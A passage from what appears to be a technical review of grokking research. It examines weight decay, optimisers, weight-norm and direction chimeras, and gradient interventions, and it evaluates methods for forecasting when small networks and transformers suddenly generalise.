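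Tian also derives how much data a network needs to learn the features. For modular addition, the fraction of examples needed for training falls roughly as (ln M)/M, where M is the modulus, and experiments matched this trend well. This threshold determines whether a network can generalise, but not when it does so.

### Testing the dependence on weight decay

If the signal that drives feature learning is proportional to the weight decay λ, the time to grok should be proportional to 1/λ. (Tian writes weight decay as η, the usual symbol for the learning rate.) Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, tested this prediction on Tian's set-up, a network of 2,048 neurons trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 71. This is a different Xu from the author of the linear model.

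Xu also looked for an early warning of grokking by measuring how far the similarities between the hidden layer's responses to different examples had departed from the pattern expected of random features. The warning time is the number of epochs between this measure passing a threshold and test accuracy passing 50%.

| Weight decay | Measure passes threshold | Test accuracy passes 50% | Warning time |
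|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 23 | 102 | 79 |
| 0.0002 | 17 | 101 | 84 |
| 0.0001 | 20 | 174 | 154 |
| 0.00005 | 185 | 312 | 127 |
| 0.00001 (one seed) | 527 | 1,094 | 567 |

Xu concludes that the results preserve the 1/λ scaling, mainly because the last network reached 99% test accuracy at epoch 1,527, compared with about 2,000 expected from the runs at 0.0001. But that result comes from a single seed, and the warning times do not follow 1/λ. Reducing weight decay tenfold, from 0.0005 to 0.00005, should have lengthened the warning tenfold but lengthened it by a factor of only 1.6.

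The epochs at which test accuracy passed 50% fit better if only part of the delay depends on weight decay. A fixed 80 epochs plus 0.01/λ comes within about 30% of all five. This would make sense if the lazy stage and the early signal last about as long at every weight decay. The two constants are a rough fit to the results, not a prediction from Tian's theory.

The warning measure is also a poor predictor of whether a network will grok. In 60 further runs with various moduli and training fractions, it passed the threshold between about epochs 11 and 25 every time, even in networks that never generalised. When Xu replaced the squared activation with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and is used in the running case, the measure was above the threshold from the start.

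Tian's prediction that similar neurons repel each other held up much better. Among the 200 most similar pairs of neurons, the predicted sign was right for about 87% at epoch 50 and 98.5% at epoch 300, and the rule also held with ReLU. But agreement passed 95% only around epoch 175, about 35 epochs after test accuracy reached 99%, so the later strengthening can't have caused the jump in test accuracy.

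### From solved models to the transformer

None of these theories derives the grokking step of the running case, whose transformer differs from all their main settings.

| Source | Main setting | What it predicts about time |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Two-layer network learning a quadratic function | Which changes lengthen the delay |
| Gning and Dohmatob | One core feature, already in the input | A time for large training sets and weak core features |
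| Xu and colleagues | Linear model with fixed features | A minimum number of steps |
| He and colleagues | Two layers, squared activation, complete table, small initial weights | How the time for one frequency to win scales |
| Wang and colleagues | Two layers, small initial weights | Which frequencies grow first, but not the grokking step |
| Tian | Two layers, squared error | How the strength of the learning signal scales |

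The models that predict a number of steps leave out the hardest part, how features are learned, because their features are fixed or already in the input. The theories in which a network builds its own features rely on approximations that hold mainly early in training, while the weights are small or the features are still nearly random. These theories therefore explain less about the later period, when the general solution overtakes the memorised one.

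Tian's scaling also depends on a squared-error loss. The running case used cross-entropy, a loss based on probabilities, which leaves some error even at 100% training accuracy. The hidden layers could therefore keep learning without weight decay, and the signal need not be proportional to weight decay. *Omnigrok* found an inverse relation between weight decay and the time to generalise in that set-up, which fits both Tian's argument and the shrinking-weights view.

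## Experiments that separate the algorithm from its arrival time

The views described so far differ on two points that experiments can test. The first is whether the same algorithm can appear after very different delays. If it can, knowing the algorithm is not enough to explain when the network grokked. The second is whether changing a proposed cause, such as the weight norm, changes when the network generalises. If researchers can make a lasting change to the proposed cause without affecting the timing, that cause does not determine the timing.

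### One algorithm, many delays

The simplest way to get the same algorithm sooner is to train on more data. Nanda and colleagues kept the task, architecture and optimiser the same and varied how much of the addition table their networks trained on. Networks trained on 30% of the table grokked after a delay of thousands of steps, while those trained on enough of it had a much shorter delay, and both learned a version of the Fourier algorithm. But a larger training set gives a network more to memorise as well as more information about the rule, and it changes the gradient at every step. The algorithm also described the network trained on 80% of the table less closely. The comparison therefore helps explain why there is a delay at all, but it can't explain why one network trained on 30% groks later than another.

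*Grokking Can Be Steered* offers a cleaner comparison, because it keeps the amount of data fixed and changes only the learning rule. Its networks have two hidden layers of 256 neurons and no attention, and train on 60% of the addition table modulo 31. The table below compares nine optimisers, with delays given as ranges over three seeds. The second column gives the number of equally strong neurons that would spread the computation as widely as the network's first hidden layer does. The third gives the share of the variation in the scores that is explained by the cosines of the Fourier algorithm.

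| Optimiser | Delay in steps | Neurons in effective use | Variance explained by cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | 500–650 | 155 | 55% |
| Lion | 650–700 | 123 | 56% |
| RMSProp | 1,200–1,350 | 127 | 52% |
| Adafactor | 1,200–1,350 | 125 | 55% |
| Adam | 1,300–1,550 | 143 | 54% |
| LAMB | 2,150–2,400 | 145 | 46% |
| Nero | 4,450–7,000 | 252 | 46% |
| Muon | 7,450–7,800 | 126 | 50% |
| Shampoo | 12,200–13,100 | 135 | 53% |

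The longest delays are about 20 times the shortest. We couldn't guess the order of the delays from the other two columns. Lion and Muon, for example, produce circuits of nearly the same size, but Muon's delay is about 11 times as long.

It isn't certain that the networks share an algorithm, because the cosines explain only about half of the variance, compared with 95% in the running case. But the rest doesn't seem to come from a second algorithm. In networks trained with Adam, the unexplained part differed greatly from one seed to the next. A sum of cosines fitted to the training pairs alone also got every held-out pair right. None of the optimisers produced the pizza procedure, and for most of them the scores resembled those of Adam's networks about as closely as two Adam networks resemble each other. The scores for Shampoo, the slowest optimiser, were somewhat less similar (a correlation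 of 0.34, against 0.41 between Adam networks), so the claim of a shared algorithm is weakest there. The comparison between Lion and Muon doesn't have this problem.

The experiment shows that the final algorithm does not determine when a network groks, but it doesn't isolate what does. Seven of the nine optimisers used the same nominal learning rate and weight decay, but the same settings produce updates of different sizes in different optimisers. Of the other two, LARS used a learning rate 50 times higher, and Nero used no weight decay.

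Four other learning rules, including one that keeps only the sign of each gradient, memorised the training examples and stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 steps. The paper counts these as rules that don't grok. But Shampoo needed more than 12,000 steps to grok, so the 15,000-step limit looks short, and some of the four may just be slower.

The same study also changed the circuit without changing when the network grokked. The researchers let networks grok with ordinary Adam, then switched to a rule that gives every neuron a learning signal of equal strength. Within 300 steps, the computation had spread from about 60% of the neurons to more than 95%, by the same measure of effective use, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. The final checkpoints of the switched and unswitched networks would therefore contain quite different circuits, although the networks had grokked at the same step.

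### Methods that shorten the delay

Several groups have tried to make networks grok sooner. Grokfast, which Jaerin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient without changing the task or the data, so it can help explain why a network generalises when it does. But showing that the faster and slower runs learned the same algorithm requires examining both trained networks, because they could differ even if the only measured change is that accuracy rises earlier.

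Another method is to copy parts of a grokked network into a new one. Jia (2026), in *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, trained one-layer transformers on a + b modulo 113 and used their parts to initialize new networks for a related task, 2a + b. Jia rescaled each copied part to the norm it would have had in a fresh network, to transfer its structure without its size. Jia then trained the new networks on 20% of the table for up to 30,000 steps, with 12 seeds for each combination.

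| Parts copied | Networks reaching 90% accuracy | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 12 | 27,950 |
| Middle layers | 0 of 12 | 30,000 |
| Embeddings | 12 of 12 | 4,221 |
| Output weights | 12 of 12 | 2,596 |
| Embeddings and output weights | 12 of 12 | 1,675 |
| All three | 12 of 12 | 1,058 |

The averages count unfinished runs as 30,000 steps, so the true averages in the first two rows are higher. Copying everything took about a quarter as many steps as starting afresh, even including the about 5,740 steps needed to train the first network.

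In the growth equation, copying raises g0, the circuit's initial strength. The pattern also supports Nanda and colleagues' suggestion that the parts of the algorithm depend on one another. Copying the middle layers did not help by itself, but it saved more than 2,800 steps when the embeddings were copied too.

However, these runs can't show that the fast and slow networks share an algorithm, because ten of the twelve networks that started afresh had not generalised by step 30,000 and so had no finished algorithm to compare. Copying may also change which circuit a network ends up with, since the new network starts with waves that the old one had learned.

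### The same reasoning path with and without grokking

Two-step questions provide a test outside arithmetic. A network may have learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, yet fail to output the year Barack's wife was born. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, using 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. (They are not the He and colleagues who analysed how frequencies compete.) Their transformers reuse the same weights at successive layers, so what the network learned for the first step is also available for the second.

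The networks trained on every fact, but they saw two-step questions about only 95% of them. The researchers tested the networks on two-step questions about the other 5%. They decoded the networks' internal activity at each layer to see whether the intermediate answer, such as Michelle, appeared before the final one.

With this training set, the network grokked. It fitted its training examples by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps it began to produce the right intermediate answer for test questions, but it didn't use that answer reliably until about step 1,000,000. The researchers then added training questions that paired each withheld fact with an ordinary one. With these additions, the network answered the test questions within 300,000 steps, and every correct answer passed through the intermediate entity, as in the network that grokked.

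So the same reasoning path can form with or without a long delay. The architecture and the single facts stayed the same, but the added training questions directly taught the network how to use the withheld facts in each position. He and colleagues conclude that the path forms early, for the facts with plenty of two-step examples, and that grokking is the slow process of connecting the remaining facts to it. Their evidence that the paths are identical is coarser than the evidence for modular addition, because decoding the intermediate answer shows only that it is present. Two networks could both produce it and then use it differently.

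In a third training set, the researchers added only questions in which a withheld fact supplied the second step. The accuracy curves again looked like grokking, but the networks no longer reached the right answers through the intermediate entity, a result the researchers call fake grokking. After further training on new facts, these networks memorised the facts but couldn't combine them, whereas networks that used the intermediate entity could do so when the new fact supplied the first step. A delay followed by a jump in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the expected mechanism has formed, and a method that shortens the delay might be producing a different one.

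### Splitting weights into norm and direction

The experiments so far changed the data, the optimiser or the starting weights and then measured when an algorithm arrived. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (Truong, 2026) tested whether the weight norm sets that time. Truong was also first author on the experiments that held the norm constant.

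The idea is to treat all of a network's weights as one long list, θ, and to split it into a size and a direction:

θ = r u

where r is the weight norm and u is the list divided by its norm. A network with only two weights, 3 and 4, would have a norm of 5 and a direction of (0.6, 0.8). If another network had a norm of 13, combining its norm with the first network's direction would give weights of 7.8 and 10.4. Truong calls such a combination a *chimera*.

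The networks were one-layer transformers that learned addition or multiplication modulo 59 from half of the operation table. For each task, Truong divided 20 runs with different seeds into ten pairs, each with a *recipient* and a *donor*. Truong took a checkpoint from each run before it grokked, recombined the norms and directions of the two checkpoints in each pair to make chimeras, and trained the chimeras until they grokked. If the norm determines when a network groks, a chimera with the donor's norm should grok when the donor would have.

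To identify the final circuit, Truong measured how strong each frequency was in the chimera's embeddings and compared this spectrum with those of the two finished parent networks. The *lean* is the chimera's similarity to the donor minus its similarity to the recipient, so a positive value means the chimera ended up more like the donor.

| Chimera | Average lean, addition | Average lean, multiplication |
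|---|---|---|
| Recipient's direction, donor's norm | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Donor's direction, recipient's norm | +0.48 | +0.73 |
| Random direction, as far from the recipient's as the donor's is | −0.03 | −0.05 |

In all 40 chimeras that exchanged a norm or a direction between the parents, the final circuit was more like that of the parent that supplied the direction. The random directions rule out the possibility that any equally large disturbance would have had this effect. The optimiser could also confound the result, because AdamW's running averages of past gradients could carry information about one of the parents. Truong repeated the experiment with fresh averages, with the recipient's averages and with the donor's. In every case but one, the circuit was still more like that of the parent that supplied the direction.

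It would have been strange if the norm had determined which frequencies won, because it is a single number. The direction contains the relative sizes of all the weights, including any partly built waves. This result can't explain why training ends with the Fourier algorithm, because both parents were already developing a version of it.

Giving the recipient the donor's norm moved its grokking delay towards the donor's in 19 of the 20 pairs, but on average only about 30% of the way. For example, if the recipient would have grokked after another 2,000 steps and the donor after another 6,000, the recipient would grok after about 3,200 with the donor's norm. Truong also tried a norm halfway between the recipient's and the donor's, and the delays for the three norms fell in the expected order in 17 of 20 pairs. Exchanging the norm of only one group of layers had no effect.

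### What the chimeras mean for the norm

On the simplest norm account, the delay is the time the weights take to shrink to a certain size. Two networks with the same norm, learning rate and weight decay should then take equally long to grok from that point, whatever the directions of their weights, and the chimera's delay should have moved all the way to the donor's. The 30% figure is strong evidence against that account. It is also useful because it compares two runs of the same task with different seeds, and most of the theories don't explain why such runs differ.

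The norm could still matter despite this result, because a chimera's norm is set only once and training can then change it. Khanh and colleagues found that such one-off changes mattered far less than holding the norm at a new level throughout training. Each altered run in their experiment had the same initial weights, training examples and history as its control. They also cite a study of image classifiers in which researchers multiplied the size of a network's features by 0.3 or 3, then let training change it freely. The features returned to their usual size, and the later transition came at about the usual time.

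If the norm affects how fast the circuit grows, as those experiments suggest, a temporary change to the norm should have a modest effect. The two kinds of experiment would then be consistent, because the norm has a strong influence while it is held at an unusual level, but its value at one checkpoint is a poor predictor of how much longer the network will take to grok.

The experiment doesn't quite establish that the direction, where a partly built circuit would be, accounts for the other 70% of the delay. If the two runs had different training examples and the chimera kept the recipient's, the examples could account for some of that 70%, and Jeong and colleagues' random splits suggest that examples may matter. The overall norm also doesn't measure how size is divided among the layers. When Jia copied embeddings without rescaling them, the new networks took about 18,000 steps on average instead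 of 4,200. A chimera can't show such an effect, because changing the overall norm multiplies every layer by the same factor.

Truong also turned the recipient's direction gradually towards the donor's while keeping the recipient's norm. The final circuit stayed like the recipient's up to some point and then became like the donor's, with more than 80% of the change occurring in a single step of the scale. Recipients with a high norm, which were far from grokking, usually switched less than a third of the way through the turn. Those with a low norm, which were close to grokking, switched only after at least 64% of it. The two groups did not overlap in any of the 20 pairs.

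Truong concludes that the norm governs how easily another direction can overwrite a circuit. A simpler explanation seems just as likely, which is that the donor's circuit was stronger. Truong chose pairs with large differences in norm, so a recipient far from grokking was matched with a donor close to it, whose circuit had presumably grown further. That circuit would then dominate a mixture of the two directions even with a small share. Repeating the test with the same two directions at several norms would show which explanation is right.

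Truong also found, in 32 runs per task, that the embeddings' spectrum kept changing after test accuracy had jumped. Half of this later change took a median of 350 steps, and 90% of it took between 1,250 and 1,850. This is a reason to be cautious about using final checkpoints, because the circuit in them is not quite the one the network had when it grokked.

### Restricting where the gradient can go

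In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) tested whether a network needs to move in particular directions to grok. Xu trained two-layer transformers on four operations modulo 97 and recorded how their attention weights changed. Most of the change lay along a few directions, and a single direction accounted for 68 to 83% of the variance, although the networks have about 290,000 weights.

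Xu then trained the networks again and, from step 500 onwards, weakened every part of the gradient outside 16 of these main directions:

new gradient = g∥ + (1 − s) g⊥

Here g∥ is the part of the gradient along the 16 directions, g⊥ is the rest, and s is the suppression strength. The task, the architecture and the weight decay setting stayed the same. Removing three-quarters of g⊥ delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, or 20 to 25%. Removing all of it prevented grokking in all 12 runs.

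In a control where Xu kept 16 random directions instead, full suppression also stopped grokking. Confining a network with 290,000 weights to any 16 directions is too restrictive, so that last result doesn't show which directions matter.

The partial suppression is potentially more useful, because it changed the grokking step by fewer than 50 steps when the directions were random. The experiment left the learned directions alone and weakened the rest of the gradient, so if anything it shows that networks need to move outside those directions. Xu instead concludes that grokking needs access to specific learned directions. The control is also weaker than it looks, because sixteen random directions out of 290,000 contain almost none of the gradient. Weakening everything else therefore shrinks practically the whole gradient by the same factor, and AdamW's rescaling of gradients cancels most of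 such a change. The networks in the control probably trained almost normally, while the main experiment changed the balance between parts of the gradient.

The experiment shows that interfering with the attention weights' usual movement can slow grokking down, but it doesn't identify a quantity whose growth determines the step at which grokking occurs.

Xu also tested whether the *commutator defect*, which grows before networks grok, causes grokking. The defect measures whether the order of two updates matters. To compute it, one trains on one batch of examples and then another, repeats this in the opposite order, and compares the resulting weights, which differ when the loss surface is strongly curved. To increase the defect, Xu periodically pushed the weights in the direction of this difference, by 50 to 500 times the size of an ordinary gradient step. All 27 runs, including those with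 random pushes, still grokked at around step 3,200. In modular arithmetic, the defect thus seems to rise before grokking without causing it.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) repeated the tests on two sequence tasks and got a different result. In the first, a network predicts the nesting depth at each position in a string of brackets. A single push brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500 from the same initial weights, and suppressing movement outside the main directions delayed it to about step 4,500. The second task, SCAN, is to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. On SCAN, a single push prevented grokking within the training budget, while repeated random noise led to grokking at about step 8,500, which Xu reports as a speed-up of about 32% over the fastest run without intervention.

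The SCAN figure is weak evidence. The untouched runs in that comparison took between 9,500 and 17,500 steps, so the improvement over the fastest is closer to 11%. Elsewhere in the paper, untouched networks with the same learning rate needed only 6,500 to 7,200 steps. The result for brackets is more convincing, but a push large enough to have an effect may do more than raise the defect. For instance, it could damage the memorised solution and so remove the main obstacle to generalising.

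### Keeping representations from settling

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* tests another candidate, a change in the representations just before a network's output layer. *Spectral entropy* measures how evenly the variation in these representations is spread across directions. It is 1 if the variation is equal in all directions and 0 if it all lies along one. In modular addition, spectral entropy falls steadily during the plateau as the waves become dominant.

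To slow this fall, the researchers blended each training example's representation with that of another example in the same batch at every training step, keeping 90% of the original. The network was learning addition modulo 97 from 20% of the table.

| Condition | Networks that grokked within 50,000 steps | Average grokking step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Blending | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
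| Blending, with the norm kept at its usual values | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

Blending alone delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average (p = 0.044). That delay is modest compared with the ordinary variation between seeds, since five untouched networks in a separate set of runs grokked between steps 9,200 and 26,500. The evidence for a delay is much stronger when the researchers also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of ordinary training. The average delay was then about 8,300 steps (p = 0.00005), excluding two networks that had still not grokked.

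The norm followed its usual course, so a pure norm account can't explain why these networks grokked late, just as it can't explain the chimeras. This result bears on why grokking happens at a particular step, but it compares averages under different training conditions and doesn't explain the differences between seeds.

It is less clear whether the entropy itself caused the delay. The paper acknowledges that blending may also alter how gradients flow through the network and how the optimiser scales them. Blending also requires the network to give the right answer from a representation that is one-tenth another example's, which could slow the learning of waves even if the entropy played no part. A stronger test would change the entropy in several unrelated ways and check whether the delay changed with it each time.

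Low entropy is not enough for grokking. In a network without attention trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, well below the level at which the transformers grokked, while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The network's representations had become concentrated in a few directions that were no use for addition. The paper suggests that networks without attention are poorly suited to learning waves. That can't be the whole reason, because Khanh and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, report that some networks without attention do grok on the same task with the same modulus.

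### An earlier test in a language model

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Angelica Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides a precedent for this kind of test, in the experiment on syntactic structure that Biderman and colleagues cite. Chen and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Partway through training, some of its attention heads abruptly begin to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The model's performance on grammar tests improves afterwards.

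That order of events alone does not show that the attention pattern causes the improvement. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the architecture and text the same but added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. Under the penalty, the pattern did not form as usual and the model did worse on grammar. Lifting the penalty partway through training allowed the pattern to form after that point, which gave the researchers some control over when it appeared.

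Of the grokking experiments, Jeong and colleagues' rotations towards the right subspace during the plateau are the most similar to Chen and colleagues' experiment, because they also interfere with a structure while it is forming. The penalty that Chen and colleagues used had side effects. It discouraged all attention between the affected words, whatever its purpose, and pushed the model towards other ways of predicting missing words. Chen and colleagues also found that suppressing the pattern briefly at the start could produce a better final model, which suggests that the pattern competes with other useful things the model could be learning at that stage.

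The case also differs from grokking because a language model trained on a large body of text doesn't first memorise its examples and generalise much later, so the experiment can't explain that delay. It does provide evidence about when a new ability appears and whether an internal structure has to form first.

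## Forecasting the transition, and the measurements still needed

A theory that correctly explains when a network groks should also help forecast grokking during training. Forecasting is a harder test than fitting a formula to completed runs, because nobody can choose the measure or the threshold after seeing the outcome. But a signal can forecast an event without causing it, as a falling barometer forecasts a storm. A correct theory can also forecast badly, for instance if rounding errors early in training grow into large differences later.

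### How to score a forecast

The *lead time* of a forecast is the number of steps between the forecast and the event. A *false alarm* is a forecast of grokking in a run that never groks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of such runs that receive one. When a forecast gives a range of steps instead of a single step, its *coverage* is the share of runs in which the event falls inside the range, so 90% confidence ranges should have a coverage of about 90%. In a *blind test*, researchers fix the whole forecasting rule before they see the test runs and then score it once.

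A forecast can do well on one of these scores and still be useless. A rule that raises an alarm at step 1 of every run never misses a transition and has the longest possible lead time. We need runs that never grok to reveal its false alarms. Similarly, a predicted range that spans the whole run covers every event but is too wide to be useful.

### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to forecast grokking in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In networks that later generalised, the training loss tended to oscillate early on. They measured this by removing the slow trend from the loss over the first 400 steps and calculating the variance of what was left. The settings that produced these oscillations were largely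 the ones that generalised within 10,000 steps. In one example, the network had fitted its training examples by step 300 but generalised only at around step 7,000, so a reliable early sign would have avoided most of the training needed to see whether it would generalise.

Notsawo and colleagues use oscillations to predict whether a network will generalise, but not when. They also counted every network that generalised as grokking, even without a long delay. They compared networks trained with different settings, which a forecaster knows before training starts, so the oscillations are useful only if they improve on a prediction made from the settings alone. High learning rates also made the oscillations stronger without leading to grokking.

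It is hard to say when a network has failed to grok, because nobody can train it forever. One study estimated the usual generalisation step for each training fraction and gave up on a run 1,000 steps after that. It therefore counted any network that would have generalised later than that as a failure.

### Forecasts from the weight norm

Truong and colleagues turned their norm-separation delay law into a forecast of the actual step. Once a network has memorised its examples, they follow its squared weight norm V for up to 100 steps and fit the curve

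V ≈ Aρ^t + C

The fit gives the rate at which the norm is falling, 1 − ρ, and the level C at which it should settle. The predicted delay is then ln(V_mem/C)/(1 − ρ), where V_mem is the squared norm at the memorisation step. This forecast is available almost as soon as the delay begins.

In a test on 60 seeds of addition modulo 97, the forecasts had an average error of 34.6% of the true delay, and all were within a factor of two. The forecast was too long in 57 of the 60 runs.

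Always guessing the average delay would have been much simpler and more accurate than using the formula. The standard deviation of the delay across seeds was about 19% of the mean, so this guess would typically have been off by about 15%. But the formula can be applied to untried settings, and shortening all its forecasts by a quarter would remove most of the bias. That correction would not help distinguish fast seeds from slow ones, and in the ten standard runs discussed earlier, the predicted and measured delays were uncorrelated. Because all 60 networks grokked, the test also can't measure how often the formula would forecast grokking that never happens.

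Related forecasts are also sensitive to the random seed. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) uses the same modulus, learning rate and weight decay, and its fitted constant varied by 32% over 13 seeds. Changing the fitting method affected the constant much less.

Predicting runs at new settings adds further error. Kataria repeatedly fitted a formula for the grokking step without the runs at one value of a setting, such as one learning rate, and then used it to predict those runs. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and one in ten was wrong by a factor of at least 2.5. The grokking step typically varied by only 8% between seeds, so chance explains little of this error.

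### Long warnings and false alarms

Xu reports much longer warning times from the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two updates matters. An alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level. On SCAN, the task of translating commands into actions, the alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked, by up to 112,000 steps. It did not go off in the remaining run.

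These long lead times are little help in predicting when a network will grok. In three runs on the bracket task with the same learning rate, the alarm came at step 200 each time, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu also finds that the lead time grows faster than the grokking step and presents this as a scaling law, but an alarm at a fixed step would produce the same pattern. If the alarm always came at step 1,000, a network that grokked at step 2,000 would have a lead time of 1,000 steps, and one that grokked at step 10,000 would have a lead time of 9,000. The grokking step would be five times as large, and the lead time nine times as long.

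False alarms may be a problem too. In modular arithmetic, the defect also grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok. That exceeds the tenfold rise required for an alarm, but the defect must also reach a minimum level of 20.

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) reports both lead times and false alarms. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who derived waves from the training data.) Wang, Ying and Kanamori track the probability a network gives to the right answer on 100 of its training examples. For each short stretch of training, they fit a simple linear rule to the way these probabilities change. The *residual* is the part of the change that the rule fails to reproduce, and it should rise when the network is reorganising. They tested several alarm thresholds, each a multiple of the run's usual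 residual, on five runs that grokked and 12 that did not.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times the usual residual | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Above 10 times, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Above 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

Six of the ten alarms from the middle rule, the researchers' chosen standard, were false. On a different group of seeds, the rule caught none of the runs that grokked. Training stopped at step 6,000, so some of the 12 negatives might have grokked with more training.

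The same study shows that a signal can distinguish runs that will grok from those that won't, yet fail to give warning. When Wang and colleagues scored each run by the largest value a signal reached, the weight norm separated grokking from non-grokking runs almost perfectly. But when they set an alarm threshold for the weight norm on one group of seeds, it produced no alarms on the grokking runs in another. They also tried halving the learning rate whenever the residual set off an alarm, but this did not reliably bring grokking forward, and a tenth of the runs failed.

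### Testing forecasts on 466 grokking runs

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports the most thorough tests. Howe used 466 runs, in which either transformers learned modular arithmetic or simple networks learned to classify handwritten digits in the *Omnigrok* set-up. Many runs came from earlier experiments that had changed the time of grokking by a factor of up to about 100, by steering the networks' representations or holding their norm fixed. A forecaster could raise only one alarm per run. Howe set its threshold on a separate group of runs and allowed false alarms in at most 5% of the runs that never grokked.

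On the digit task, the best forecaster combined several signals, including the norm. Its median lead time on new seeds was 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, and it gave no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure. On further runs that Howe trained after finalizing the predictions, the lead time was 18,000 steps.

Howe then fitted forecasters to ordinary runs alone and tested them on runs with interventions. The median lead time from the norm signal fell to zero. The norm had predicted the timing of generalisation well in ordinary training, but the interventions held it at values where ordinary networks never generalise, and these networks generalised anyway. The best forecaster also failed, because it relied on the norm to rule out false alarms. Like the chimera experiment, this result shows that a signal can predict generalisation without causing it.

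A simpler signal, based only on the content of the network's representations, still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms on runs that only looked about to grok. When Howe combined it with a range of suitable norms taken from earlier experiments, it detected every grokking run, with a lead time of 12,400 steps under intervention. So the norm was still useful as a condition for generalising, even though it had failed to predict when the network would generalise.

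The results were much worse on modular arithmetic, although this is the task whose finished algorithm researchers know best. No forecaster could stay within the 5% limit, because in some runs the network had formed the right structure but could not generalise. These blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs showed before grokking.

This is a serious problem for explaining the timing by the growth of the right structure alone. The best reply is that the algorithm's parts depend on one another, so a network with excellent representations can still lack another part, or its memorised solution can still outweigh the new one. This is plausible, but a progress measure would then have to cover the whole circuit and whatever competes with it.

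Howe also tested a signal that required no labels and seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a confirmation test with the rule fixed in advance, the signal gave false alarms, and it turned out to detect mainly the interventions.

### Forecasting the induction head

Howe had more success with the induction head, the part of a language model that continues repeated sequences. It relies on another attention head, the *previous-token head*, which tracks the preceding symbol. The previous-token head has to form first, so it is a natural early sign of the induction head.

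Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. They learned to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head formed before this in every run, by a median of 975 steps, and seeds in which it formed earlier nearly always learned copying earlier (rank correlation 0.977). The best possible threshold on the training loss ranked the seeds equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way.

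Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast range 300 steps wide, and it covered all of the other 15. In blind tests on a wider model and on a different language, it covered 19 of 20 runs. The forecast gave no false alarms in networks trained without repeated sequences, because the previous-token head never formed in them.

Howe then designed a language to make the rule fail. In this language, the previous symbol helps to predict the next one even when there is nothing to copy, so the previous-token head is useful for another reason. The head formed in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the induction head, so the rule gave a false alarm each time. Howe had also prepared a stricter rule, which required a small improvement in copying at the same evaluation. It gave no false alarms and had a median lead time of 1,900 steps in the runs that succeeded.

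The number of steps between the two heads depends on the training settings. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event, about 84%. A rule based on this fraction covered all five runs in a third blind test. Howe does not know where the fraction comes from. Perhaps anything that slows training delays the alarm and the event in proportion, in which case the fraction is useful for forecasting the event but doesn't explain its timing.

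The tests cover one ability in small models, and each blind test changed only one or two things. The method also requires a known precursor, which most abilities lack, and a supply of blocked runs, which developers of the largest models do not have. The grokking evidence is further limited because Howe's slowest network took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest, a much narrower range than among the permutation networks.

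### What to fix before training

Modular addition and the permutation table are the natural places to start a better experiment, because researchers already know what the finished circuits look like.

Researchers should set the accuracy thresholds in advance and require accuracy to stay above them. In one of Xu's bracket runs, test accuracy first passed 98% at step 900, but it did not stay there for three evaluations in a row until step 11,900. The commutator defect also triggered its alarm at step 900. Its lead time in this run is therefore 11,000 steps if grokking requires sustained accuracy, but zero if the first crossing counts.

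Researchers should also save checkpoints often. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) checked accuracy only every 200 epochs, so it can't detect timing differences smaller than that. Measuring how fast a circuit grows requires two checkpoints close together. Saving them often takes little storage for small networks. In the running case, saving the weights and the optimiser's state every 100 steps for 40,000 steps would take about a gigabyte.

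The experiment needs many seeds because single runs can mislead, as *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) shows. Ootani trained a transformer with fewer than 12,000 weights on modular arithmetic with moduli of 10 and below. Single runs suggested three false conclusions: that one task was too hard for the network, that the number of processor threads decided whether it grokked, and that running on a graphics processor suppressed grokking. With more training data, the network learned the supposedly too-hard task almost perfectly.

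The number of threads affects only the order in which a computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. Ootani trained 300 seeds with one thread and again with four. Whether the network grokked changed for 49 seeds, but the total that grokked only rose from 74 to 81. Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, while the total went from 86 to 85. Training lasted at most 1,500 epochs, so some of these networks may have grokked just before the limit in one run and would have grokked just after it in the other.

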